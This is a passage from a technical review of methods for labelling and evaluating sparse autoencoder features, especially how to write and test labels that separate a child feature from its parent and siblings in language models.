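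*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose single-pass label was expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The paper's agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls for each hypothesis, and ranked the labels on seven measures. All four revisions identified informal French, a restriction that the first label had left out and the kind that a differential label has to supply.

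The loop used 13 model calls per feature instead of one and cost about 34 times as much, though still less than one cent per feature with GPT-4o mini. A labeller could save money by revising only the first labels that fail to separate a child feature from its parent.

### Labels that grow into lists

An explainer can deal with any counterexample by adding an exception to its label. After a few rounds, the label may list the contexts the explainer has seen instead of giving a rule that applies to new ones. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, one feature's original label was "Terms related to medical research and methodologies", which is seven words long. By the third revision, the label had 22 words and covered pharmacology, geometry, English compounds, Spanish morphology and noun-adjective agreement. This revised label ranked last of six candidates, while the original ranked second.

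Lists can also appear without any revision. Parkhamchuk and Payne found an 89-word Delphi label that listed days of the week and time ranges, where a 14-word description of times in event announcements would have been enough.

A fixed word limit keeps labels from growing into long lists, but a short list can be right. For example, replacing "don't or won't" with "a negative word" would make the label wrong. An addition such as "or won't" should stay if it improves the label on many new contexts, and should be removed if it covers only the passage that prompted it.

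If two very different descriptions each fit part of the child's contexts, the child may respond to two unrelated things. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent flags such features and reports both descriptions. This seems better than combining them into one sentence, because it shows readers that the child has no single difference from its parent.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The highest score among many candidate labels usually overstates that label's quality, because it partly reflects luck. The table shows what to expect if a labeller tests equally good labels on 40 child contexts and 40 parent-only contexts and keeps the one with the highest score. The calculation assumes that chance affects each label's score independently.

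| Candidates | Best score if all are random guesses | Best score if all have a true balanced accuracy of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With 60 candidates, a label no better than a coin toss would appear to have found a weak but real difference. This inflation is smaller when candidates paraphrase each other, because they make similar mistakes. Zhong and colleagues saw such repetition in 2023, when their system listed both the staff's "rude and unprofessional attitude" and staff being "rude and unhelpful" as discoveries.

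This effect makes Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main result hard to interpret. They report that a revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The figures for the two stronger models are therefore close to chance, and the figure for GPT-4o mini is below it.

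The revisions may still be better on average. Revisions of one label tend to resemble each other, so one of four revisions is less likely to win by luck than one of four independent labels. It would be fairer to choose one revision in advance and test it against the original on new contexts.

The 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues shows that scores can fall sharply on new data. They used half of each collection of texts to propose and select differences, and kept the other half for validation. For the five discoveries they describe in detail, the average gap between the two groups of texts fell from 0.25 on the first half, as judged by a language model, to 0.11 on the second, as judged by people. The change of judge may account for some of the drop. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to propose differences that the automatic judge scored highly. The automatic score rose from 0.22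 to 0.37, but the human score rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

Testing many families creates the same problem on a larger scale, since some worthless labels will pass by luck. Zhong and colleagues tested 21 discoveries on the validation half and kept 13, using a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. This correction can fail if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* describes a method that remains valid in that case, but it tests whether features have causal effects and would need to be adapted for labels.

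### A procedure for one child

The following procedure combines these methods and uses the allocation of contexts suggested earlier. No one has tested it as a whole.

1. Make four prompts, each with a different random half of the contexts set aside for writing the label, and ask for three candidates from each. Merge any paraphrases.
2. Divide the revision contexts into two halves, each with 20 child contexts and 20 parent-only ones.
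3. Score the candidates on the first half. Show the explainer the mistakes of the best two and ask for a revision of each. Allow at most two rounds.
4. Score all the originals and revisions on the second half, which has supplied no counterexamples. Choose the best, and prefer the shorter label when the scores are close.
5. Score the chosen label once on the final test contexts and report that result, even if it is disappointing.

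The fourth step should use a wide margin for what counts as "close". With 20 contexts of each kind, the score of a label with a true balanced accuracy of 0.80 typically varies by about 0.06 from sample to sample, so a gain of 0.02 does not justify a longer label. If no candidate scores clearly above 0.5 on the second half, the child should keep its ordinary label.

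## Scoring whether the label separates the child from its parent and siblings

The score depends heavily on which non-activating contexts the test includes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis, to be judged by whether it "discriminates the intended property from alternatives". For a child feature, the relevant alternatives are contexts where the parent activates but the child does not.

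### Why random negatives cannot test the difference

A child's label that merely repeats the parent's can score almost perfectly against random negatives, as the first section showed. The size of the problem depends on the share $s$ of the negatives on which the parent fires. If the scorer makes no mistakes, the balanced accuracy of the parent's label is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - s)}{2} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

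A perfect label for the child scores 1 with any set of negatives, so its score is $s/2$ higher than the parent label's.

With random negatives, $s$ is the share of ordinary text on which the parent fires. If the parent fires in one context in 100, the gap is 0.005, far less than the chance variation between samples. A bigger sample would help, but the labeller would need about 1,000 random negatives to get ten that activate this parent, and about 100,000 for a parent that fires in one context in 10,000.

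Random negatives can also give the worse of two labels a higher score. A narrower label usually misses a few of the child's contexts, which lowers its score. It also excludes many more parent-only contexts, but this barely raises its score because the test contains almost none of them. A labeller who chooses between candidates by this score will therefore tend to choose the parent's label.

Negatives that resemble the child's contexts are better, and Ma and colleagues report that scoring with them exposed biases in existing labelling methods. But some of these negatives may not activate the parent. If the parent fires on only half of them, the parent's label still scores 0.75.

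The solution is to take all negatives from parent-only contexts, which makes $s$ equal to 1. The parent's label then scores 0.5. This test can be called detection within the parent, although that is not an established name.

### Detection within the parent

The test uses the contexts set aside for final scoring and has five steps:

1. Take 100 child contexts and 100 parent-only contexts. Mark the token on which the parent fires in each one.
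2. Combine the parent's label and the difference into one description, such as "the word stop, where it comes after don't or won't".
3. Show the scorer the description and one context at a time, in random order. Ask whether the marked token fits the description.
4. Calculate the balanced accuracy.
5. Count the mistakes on sibling contexts separately from those on the remainder.

Words after the marked token cannot have affected the feature, but they may influence the scorer. Delisle and Tan avoided this by ending each excerpt at the target token and including up to 32 tokens before it.

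Paulo and colleagues showed the scorer five contexts at once, which takes less compute. But the scorer can then compare the contexts with each other, and may be biased toward marking some of them as fitting. Judging them one at a time avoids this.

The table shows an invented test of three labels, with 100 contexts of each kind. The random contexts are included for comparison.

| Label | Child contexts accepted | Parent-only contexts accepted | Random contexts accepted | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, within the parent |
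|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word stop | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Stop after don't | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Stop after a negation such as don't or won't | 95 | 3 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.96 |

"The word stop" scores highest of the three labels with random negatives but lowest with negatives from within the parent. The other two labels score nearly the same on both tests because almost no negatives of either kind match them.

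The labeller can use the individual mistakes to improve a label, but would then need new contexts to test the revised version. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses 40 child contexts, presumably those with "won't". The negation label wrongly accepts three parent-only contexts, which might include "She can't stop laughing".

A low score can also result from the scorer's mistakes. EleutherAI found that the size of the scoring model affected detection scores even when the labels stayed the same. Scores from different scorers are therefore not comparable, and someone should read a sample of the mistakes before concluding that the label is wrong.

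Detection within the parent does not test whether the description's genus is too broad. "Any word that comes after don't or won't" would score very well because the marked word is always "stop" among the parent's activations, but in ordinary text it would also match "don't worry". Random negatives would seldom reveal the error because few of them would contain such phrases. A better check is to search for passages that fit the difference but do not activate the parent, and to confirm that the scorer rejects them when given the full description.

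### Graded answers

Some scorers can give a confidence score instead of only a yes or no. Delisle and Tan compared the probabilities that the scoring model gave to "Yes" and "No", then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating context scores higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one. As with balanced accuracy, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The AUROC is useful when a scorer is too strict or too lenient, because it does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no. If a scorer rejects half of the child contexts but still gives every child context a higher probability than any parent-only context, the balanced accuracy is 0.75. The AUROC is 1, because the label still distinguishes the two groups perfectly.

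A labeller could also compare the scorer's confidence with the strength of the feature's activation, but the choice of measure matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested several measures on neurons with known concepts in a model that classifies birds. Adding 1 to every activation cut cosine similarity's score for identifying the right concepts from 99.07% to 0.93%, but left the other measures unchanged. Cosine similarity failed because it matches neurons that have a high average activation with generic concepts that are nearly always present. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first.

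### Precision and sampling error

Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, but a child usually fires on only a small part of its parent's contexts. Someone who uses the label to find the child's contexts will want to know its precision, the share of accepted contexts that really activate the child. Let $\pi$ be the share of the parent's contexts on which the child fires, $a$ the share of child contexts that the label accepts, and $b$ the share of parent-only contexts that it accepts. Then

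$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1 - \pi) b}$$

The table gives the precision of the three invented labels for two values of $\pi$.

| Label | Child fires on 20% of parent contexts | Child fires on 5% of parent contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The word stop | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Stop after don't | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Stop after a negation such as don't or won't | 0.89 | 0.63 |

For a rare child, even a good label accepts many wrong contexts. Precision also doesn't reflect the main weakness of "stop after don't", which misses 40% of the child's contexts but has almost the same precision as the negation label. The labeller should therefore report $a$ and $b$ as well as any summary.

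The formula assumes that the parent-only sample has the same mixture of contexts as ordinary text, which is not true if the labeller has set quotas for siblings. Suppose the sample contains 50 sibling contexts and 50 from the remainder, and all three of the negation label's mistakes are in the remainder. The error rate there is 6%. If the remainder makes up 80% of the parent-only contexts in ordinary text, the correct value of $b$ is 4.8% instead of 3%, and the precision falls from 0.89 to 0.83.

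The standard error of the balanced accuracy shows how much it would typically vary between samples. With $n_C$ child contexts and $n_P$ parent-only contexts, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_C} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n_P}}$$

For the negation label this is 0.014, giving a 95% interval of about 0.93 to 0.99. For "stop after don't" it is 0.025, giving an interval of about 0.74 to 0.84. The difference between the labels is much too large to be due to chance.

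The formula gives a standard error of zero for "the word stop" because the scorer accepted every context. The result is still uncertain, since accepting 100 of 100 contexts is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as about 96%. For a label that performs at chance, the standard error is 0.035, so a score of 0.55 is only weak evidence of a real difference.

Precision is less certain than balanced accuracy because it depends on a few errors. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 8%. At the upper end, the negation label's precision would be about 0.74 instead of 0.89.

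### Scores against neighbouring features

No one appears to have published scores from detection within the parent. The nearest evidence comes from tests that use other features' contexts as negative examples.

In EleutherAI's neighbour scoring, described earlier, balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, but some of the supposed negatives probably activated the feature under test. A calculation shows how much this flaw could explain. Suppose the feature really fired on a share $q$ of the supposed negatives. If the label accepts a share $a$ of activating contexts and $b$ of truly non-activating ones, its measured margin over chance is

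$$\text{balanced accuracy} - 0.5 = (1 - q)\,\frac{a - b}{2}$$

The errors in the test therefore multiply the margin above 0.50 by $1 - q$, where $q$ is the share of supposed negatives on which the feature fired. If these errors alone caused a fall from 0.80 to 0.55, they shrank the margin from 0.30 to 0.05, and $q$ must have been five sixths. That is conceivable for near-duplicate features. If $q$ was smaller, the labels themselves must also have failed to separate neighbouring features.

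Delisle and Tan's harder negatives, described earlier, avoid this flaw. The researchers tested 100 random features from each of their SAEs for eight language models, with up to 50 contexts of each kind per feature. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote one-sentence labels and scored the other's. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight models for standard SAEs.

| Explainer and scorer | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
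|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With harder negatives, the labels lost 30% to 40% of their margin over chance but still scored above chance for every model, at 0.64 to 0.71. This suggests that ordinary labels contain some information about fine differences, though not enough to be reliable.

Dictionary size, as well as co-firing, probably contributes to the contrast with EleutherAI's result. Delisle and Tan's SAE for GPT-2 had about 3,000 features, while EleutherAI's main one had about 132,000. Features in a larger dictionary tend to have closer neighbours, so siblings in a wide SAE may be harder to tell apart than Delisle and Tan's averages suggest.

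Features with similar directions are also a poor substitute for features from the same family. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that cosine similarity measures whether two features contribute in similar directions, but not whether they are active on the same tokens. If the parent does not fire on a similar feature's contexts, the parent's label could also do well on this test.

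### Goodfire's distractor test

*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another strict test, run on an SAE for Llama 3 8B. The scorer reads one feature's label and four examples, three of which are distractors from features with similar labels. It has to pick the one that activates the labeled feature, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

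To find the distractors, the researchers embedded all the labels and looked up the ten closest to the one under test. They repeated the choice ten times for each feature. Goodfire concluded that its labels "distinguish between even similar features". It charted the results but did not state an overall success rate in the text.

Paulo and colleagues cite Goodfire's and EleutherAI's experiments together as showing that a significant fraction of labels cannot distinguish highly similar features. That is a fair description of EleutherAI's experiment, but it is not what Goodfire concluded. Goodfire's conclusion and Paulo and colleagues' description could both fit the same chart if most features did well and a substantial minority did badly. Still, Goodfire's experiment should not count as independent support for the claim that labels fail.

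Goodfire's test is also easier than detection within the parent, partly because the scorer only has to find the best match among four examples, so a label that is too narrow can still succeed. Suppose the label is "stop after don't" and the examples are "won't stop barking", a bus stop, a command and a sentence about rain. The scorer will probably choose "won't stop barking" as the closest match, even though the label doesn't fit it. A scorer judging that example alone could reject it.

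The distractors also depend on the labels being roughly right. If an explainer wrongly labels the "stop" child "complaints about noise", its nearest labels will be about noise and complaints, so the distractors may include no siblings.

The ten repetitions are enough to estimate an average over many features, but not to judge a single label. Someone guessing at random would get at least five out of ten right about 8% of the time.

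### Five coffee features in Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether the labels of similar features match what the features respond to. They examined Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs that have about 32,000 features per layer. In layer 18 they found five features with labels about coffee, which they suspected were the result of feature splitting.

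For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the label about cafés. They then measured how strongly all five features fired on each set of terms, rescaled the activations and added them up. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded more strongly than the others to its own terms.

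| Label | The feature's own total on its terms | Highest total of another feature |
|---|---|---|
| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 1.81 |
| References to coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| References to cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 2.50 |
| References to coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 |

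Only two of the five features ranked first on the terms in their own descriptions. If the rankings were random, at least two would do so about a quarter of the time. The researchers concluded that they could not tell these features apart by their descriptions.

This is a small test, and Ronge and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative, not representative. It may also underrate some features because it uses isolated terms. For example, the feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", and does not fire on "coffee" alone.

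That feature illustrates what a differential label could add. Its label names a topic it shares with the other coffee features and leaves out the phrases that make it fire. The label "comes after 'cup of' or 'drank'" might separate it from the others much better, but no one has tested it. A test within the parent would require a feature that covers the whole group, and the study did not look for one.

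### Comparing one feature with another

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a test for the case in which one label fits several features. It compares a feature $f$ with $k$ similar features. For each similar feature $g$, it uses pairs of texts:

- $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$.
- $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.

The scorer $J$ estimates how likely it is that $f$ fires on each text, using only the label $E(f)$. The discrimination score is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order, averaged over the similar features:

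$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big]$$

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes 64 judgements. McCann has not yet run it with a language model as the scorer.

The evidence motivating this kind of scoring comes from 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. Of these, 82.1% shared their exact label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". For some of those 101, the researchers had noted finer distinctions, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", but left them out of the labels. However, the features came from two language models and many layers, so 82.1% does not measure how often siblings in one SAE share a label.

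Discrimination scoring works for siblings but not for a parent and child. If the parent covers all of the child's contexts, no text can activate the child without activating the parent, so there are no examples of $t^+$. Detection within the parent avoids this problem because its positive examples can activate both features.

The method of choosing similar features also needs to change. McCann uses Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Siblings that never fire together have a similarity of zero, so the search would miss them. In architectures such as the H-SAE, no two siblings ever fire together. The labeller should instead use the list of siblings from the family check.

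McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that have exactly the same label. This correction needs no scorer and is useful for finding duplicates, but it is too crude for measuring quality. The hand-labelled features include 19 called "plural NPs" (noun phrases), and the correction treats that label as entirely different from "plural nouns".

### Assigning contexts among siblings

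Detection within the parent tests one label at a time, so it can miss problems that appear only when a reader sees the whole family. In an assignment test, the scorer reads all the siblings' labels and decides which one fits each context. Anthropic's sort evaluation, covered later with the controls, is a related test. The procedure for a family is:

1. Select an equal number of contexts for each sibling, all from the final test documents, and mark the token on which the parent fires.
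2. Add the same number of contexts from the remainder, where the parent fires without any of its known children.
3. Show the scorer the parent's label, all the siblings' labels in a new random order for each context, and the option "none of these".
4. Record its choices in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each feature that really fired and a column for each possible answer.

The table gives an invented result for the "stop" family, with 100 contexts in each row. The labels are "after a negation such as don't or won't", "part of bus stop" and "a command to stop".

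| What really fired | Scorer chose "negation" | Scorer chose "bus stop" | Scorer chose "command" | Scorer chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "don't" or "won't" child | 76 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| The "bus stop" sibling | 0 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| The command sibling | 3 | 1 | 93 | 3 |
| Parent alone | 6 | 3 | 2 | 89 |

The scorer is right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its main problem was assigning 19 of the child's contexts to the command sibling. These might be sentences such as "Don't stop now", which is both an order and a negation. Both labels would fit, so the scorer would have no good way to choose.

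Almost all the errors assigned the child's examples to the sibling, and only three assigned commands to the child. This suggests that the sibling's label is too broad, and changing it to "a command to stop, without don't" would probably fix it. The child's label needs no change. Detection within the parent, applied to the child, would have missed this fault because the scorer would have accepted "Don't stop now" as a negation without seeing the competing label.

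If the scorer mistakes each of two siblings for the other about equally often, their labels do not distinguish them. The labeller can then show contexts from both features to an explainer and ask it to describe a new difference. If several attempts also fail on new contexts, the split may be arbitrary, and neither feature should get a differential label for that pair.

The "none of these" option matters because a scorer that must choose a sibling, as in Goodfire's test, will pick the closest label even when none fits. That would hide labels that are too narrow and assign every context from the remainder to a child. "None of these" is also the correct answer for the contexts of a sibling that has no label because the explainer answered NONE.

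An H-SAE parent with 64 children is a harder case. At 15 words each, the labels would total just under 1,000 words and fit easily in a prompt. But random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so 50% accuracy would be far above chance and still leave many pairs of children that the labels do not separate. For large families, the labeller should look for the largest off-diagonal entries instead of relying on the average accuracy.

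### When two siblings fire

When two siblings fire on different tokens of a passage, as in "Don't stop until you reach the bus stop", the scorer has to classify only the marked token. But siblings can also fire on the same token, and then a test that allows only one answer has no correct answer.

Features with similar directions vary widely in how often they fire on the same contexts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) studied a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two language models. It paired features specific to one model with similar features specific to the other. In 60% of these pairs, the features fired mainly on different contexts, while other pairs overlapped substantially. These pairs were not siblings, but the result is a reason to measure overlap between siblings directly rather than infer it from their directions.

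In detection within the parent, a context that activates both siblings counts as a positive for each and must never be used as a negative for either.

For the assignment test, the labeller should leave contexts that activate more than one sibling out of the confusion matrix and test them separately. For each of these contexts, the scorer reads each active sibling's label on its own and judges whether it fits, and all of them should. If 30 of a child's 100 test contexts also activate one sibling, the matrix uses the other 70, and the labeller reports how many of the 30 the scorer judged to fit both labels.

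Both tests should leave out contexts where a sibling fires below its cut-off. If most of one sibling's activations fall within the other's, the two may be parent and child. The labeller should then repeat the coverage and direction tests on that pair before trying to improve the labels.

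## Testing the label on newly written text and by intervention

Two properties may always occur together in the sample, as with the complaints in the earlier example, so a label can pass every test on collected text and still name the wrong property. Punctuation can cause the same problem, for example if every passage with "won't" comes from websites that use curved apostrophes. More text from the same corpus would not help, because the properties occur together there too, so the labeller needs new text that has one property without the other.

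In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on features that fire more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, counting small effects. In the main experiments, only 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

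Gemini 3 Pro wrote new text for 248 of the features that did not respond. Some of the text contained no reasoning but used a phrase such as "Let's break down", and some paraphrased the reasoning passages. Every feature fired on some of the text without reasoning and failed to fire on some of the paraphrases. Requiring a label to have no exceptions is a very strict standard, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and few labels would pass. A labeller should instead fix the number of test sentences in advance and report the error rate.

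### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect. To test a differential label, both sentences must fit the parent's label, and only one may fit the difference. No one appears to have tried this on parent and child features. It could work as follows:

1. Give a language model the parent's label and the difference. Ask for a sentence that fits both, then for the smallest change that makes the difference false and leaves the parent's label true.
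2. Require the change to come no later than the token on which the parent fires, since later words cannot affect the activation.
3. Measure both features on both sentences. Set aside any pair in which the parent does not fire twice, and report how many there were.
4. Count a pair as passed if the child fires above its cut-off on the first sentence and not at all on the second.

The first two rows of the table form such a pair for the "stop" family. The other rows change the first sentence in different ways. All the activations are invented.

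| Sentence | Change from the first sentence | Parent's activation | Child's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's dog won't stop barking. | None | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| The neighbour's dog will stop barking. | No negation | 5.9 | 0 |
| The neighbour's dog can't stop barking. | Another negative verb | 6.0 | 0 |
| The neighbour's dog will not stop barking. | Contraction written out | 6.0 | 0 |
| A good nurse won't stop caring. | Praise instead of a complaint | 5.8 | 4.0 |

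The basic pair fits the label "comes directly after don't or won't", but it also fits "comes after a negative word" and "describes something annoying that carries on". The sentence with "can't" rules out both alternatives. The child doesn't fire on "will not stop", which means the same as "won't stop", so it responds to the contraction rather than the idea of refusing. If it had fired there, the label would have been too narrow.

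The sentence about the nurse tests the label differently. It keeps the stated difference but changes something the label implies is irrelevant, so the child should still fire. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that the right control depends on the claim. Changing the vocabulary should not stop a grammatical feature from firing, but it may stop a feature for particular words.

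If all 20 pairs pass, the true pass rate could still be about 83%. The pairs also need varied subjects and sentence structures, because 20 sentences about barking dogs amount to little more than one test.

### Anthropic's contrastive evaluation

The design comes from a contrastive evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2024 to compare SAEs. The researchers gave a language model a concept from a list of about 100, such as sarcasm, photosynthesis or a circular argument. The model wrote two sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved the concept. The researchers then looked for features that fired on only one sentence in a pair. Claude 3 Haiku read examples of text that activated such a feature and predicted which of the two sentences had made it fire.

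The scorer in that evaluation predicts from example contexts and is not given a label. A good result therefore shows that a feature behaves predictably, but not that a label describes it correctly. The pairs also come from a general list of concepts, so they may not involve the feature's parent. In the version for differential labels, the label determines which sentence should activate the child, so the test needs no scorer.

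Anthropic developed the evaluation because features often fired on only one sentence of a pair when their apparent meaning fitted both. Its example is a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Anthropic calculated accuracy both as a plain average and with more weight on strong activations. The weighted version penalizes features less for being erratic when they fire weakly.

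*CE-Bench* (2025) uses the idea on a larger scale, with 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. Whole stories can differ in many ways at once, so they are less suitable for testing a single restriction.

### When the feature is at fault

A child feature can fail to fire on a sentence that fits its label, even when the label is correct. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied this without using labels. They gave 15 contexts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

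In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of texts that had failed to activate their features "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

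Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider, which matters for child features because they usually come from wide SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The true averages may be lower, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened excerpts. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs.

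Their method can show whether a failure is due to the label or the feature. The labeller asks a writer for one set of passages based on the child's contexts and another based on its label. If the child fires on 90% of the first set and 40% of the second, the label is probably wrong or vague. If it fires on 40% of both, the feature is unreliable, and a new label is unlikely to help. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic label to the writer's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to labels that were too general.

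### Generation tests

In a generation test, a language model writes passages from a label, and the labeller measures how the feature responds. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 with ten passages for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 SAE, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the passages did not activate the feature. The test exposes labels that are too broad, since a model given the label "the word stop" will write about both bus stops and commands, even if the feature responds to only one of them. It can miss labels that are too narrow, as can the test used by the labelling agent DAFI.

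The choice of comparison passages matters as much here as the choice of negatives does in detection. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate a feature and five neutral ones. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. The parent's label could easily pass this test for a child feature, just as it can pass detection with random negatives.

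For a family of features, the comparison passages should be written from the siblings' labels, each combined with the parent's. The writer's instructions should also call for variety. A prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, specifies sentences of 15 to 30 words that vary in subject and phrasing and cover different aspects of the described pattern. The labeller then measures whether the child's activation separates the passages written for it from those written for its siblings.

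The usual summary is the AUROC, which here compares the feature's activations instead of a scorer's answers. Let $a^+$ be the child's activation on a random passage written from its own label, and $a^-$ its activation on a random passage written from a sibling's. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(a^+ > a^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(a^+ = a^-)$$

Ties are common because a sparse feature is inactive on most text. A child that fires on 60% of its own passages and none of the siblings' has an AUROC of 0.8, since the other 40% tie with every sibling passage.

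As in the assignment test, an average over a large family can hide a failure, so each sibling should have its own AUROC.

### SAE-Audit

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested labels on both collected and newly written text. The project predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, such as whether a trial will finish or stop early. It uses an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A second language model uses the feature names as evidence, so a wrong name could mislead it.

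To build the vocabulary, Shen took 20,000 passages from the eligibility criteria of 1,791 trials and divided the trials into two halves. For each feature, a language model received six passages from the first half that activated the feature and six that did not, and proposed two short names. A second model, given only the names, had to pick out the activating passages among 12 from the other half. Shen kept the better name if its Matthews correlation was at least 0.7. This measures how well yes-or-no answers match the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With 12 passages, the threshold allows one mistake, or two of the same kind.

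Only 1,772 of the 11,082 named features (16%) passed. That share is slightly inflated because the same 12 passages were used both to choose between the two names and to score the chosen name.

A separate comparison avoided this problem by using different trials for writing, choosing and scoring the names. It covered the features a simple statistical model had selected to predict each outcome. The scoring set had ten activating and ten non-activating passages. In the standard test, the activating passages were those on which the feature fired most strongly. In the harder test, they were spread evenly from weak to strong activation.

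For the generation test, a language model wrote five passages from each name. Shen then calculated how well the feature's activation separated those passages from the ones written for all the other selected features. For comparison, Shen applied the same procedure to the model's own neurons and to random directions.

| Task | Units | Passed the standard test | Passed the harder test | Generation AUROC |
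|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the trial finish? | SAE features | 46% | 25% | 0.76 |
| Will the trial finish? | Neurons | 25% | 7% | 0.68 |
| Will the trial finish? | Random directions | 20% | 4% | 0.71 |
| How many participants? | SAE features | 38% | 16% | 0.74 |
| How many participants? | Neurons | 18% | 7% | 0.56 |
| How many participants? | Random directions | 16% | 7% | 0.68 |

The SAE features did best on every measure, but in the generation test they beat random directions by only 0.05 to 0.06. An AUROC of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence on its own, because a name for a random direction can reach 0.71. Most names also failed the harder test, which suggests they described strong activations better than weak ones.

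Neither verification test checked whether a label could distinguish a child feature from its siblings. The harder test used weaker positives, but its negatives were still passages on which the feature was inactive. The generation test came closer to comparing siblings because all the names came from text about clinical trials. But Shen did not group the features into families, so most of the comparison passages probably concerned quite different criteria.

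Shen also tried a simpler measure, the share of generated passages on which a feature exceeded half of its maximum activation on example passages. Neurons and random directions scored well because they are active on almost any text. They passed this threshold on 36% to 66% of passages written for a different feature's name, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features. A labeller who counts activations should therefore also count them on passages written for sibling features.

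### Adding the child's direction

All these tests ask what makes the child fire. An intervention tests what the child does to the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector while the model writes, and compares the result with what it writes normally:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_c$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, $d_c$ the child's direction and $\alpha$ the strength. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns against replacing $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction. The replacement also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect would include the effect of the SAE's errors as well as the feature's influence.

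Paulo and colleagues turned this into an intervention score. A scorer reads text that the model wrote with the intervention and estimates how likely a given label is as a description of what the text contains more of. It does the same for text written without the intervention. If $z$ is the label, $i$ the text with the intervention and $g$ the text without it, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

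averaged over prompts. A positive score means that the intervention made the label a better description of the output.

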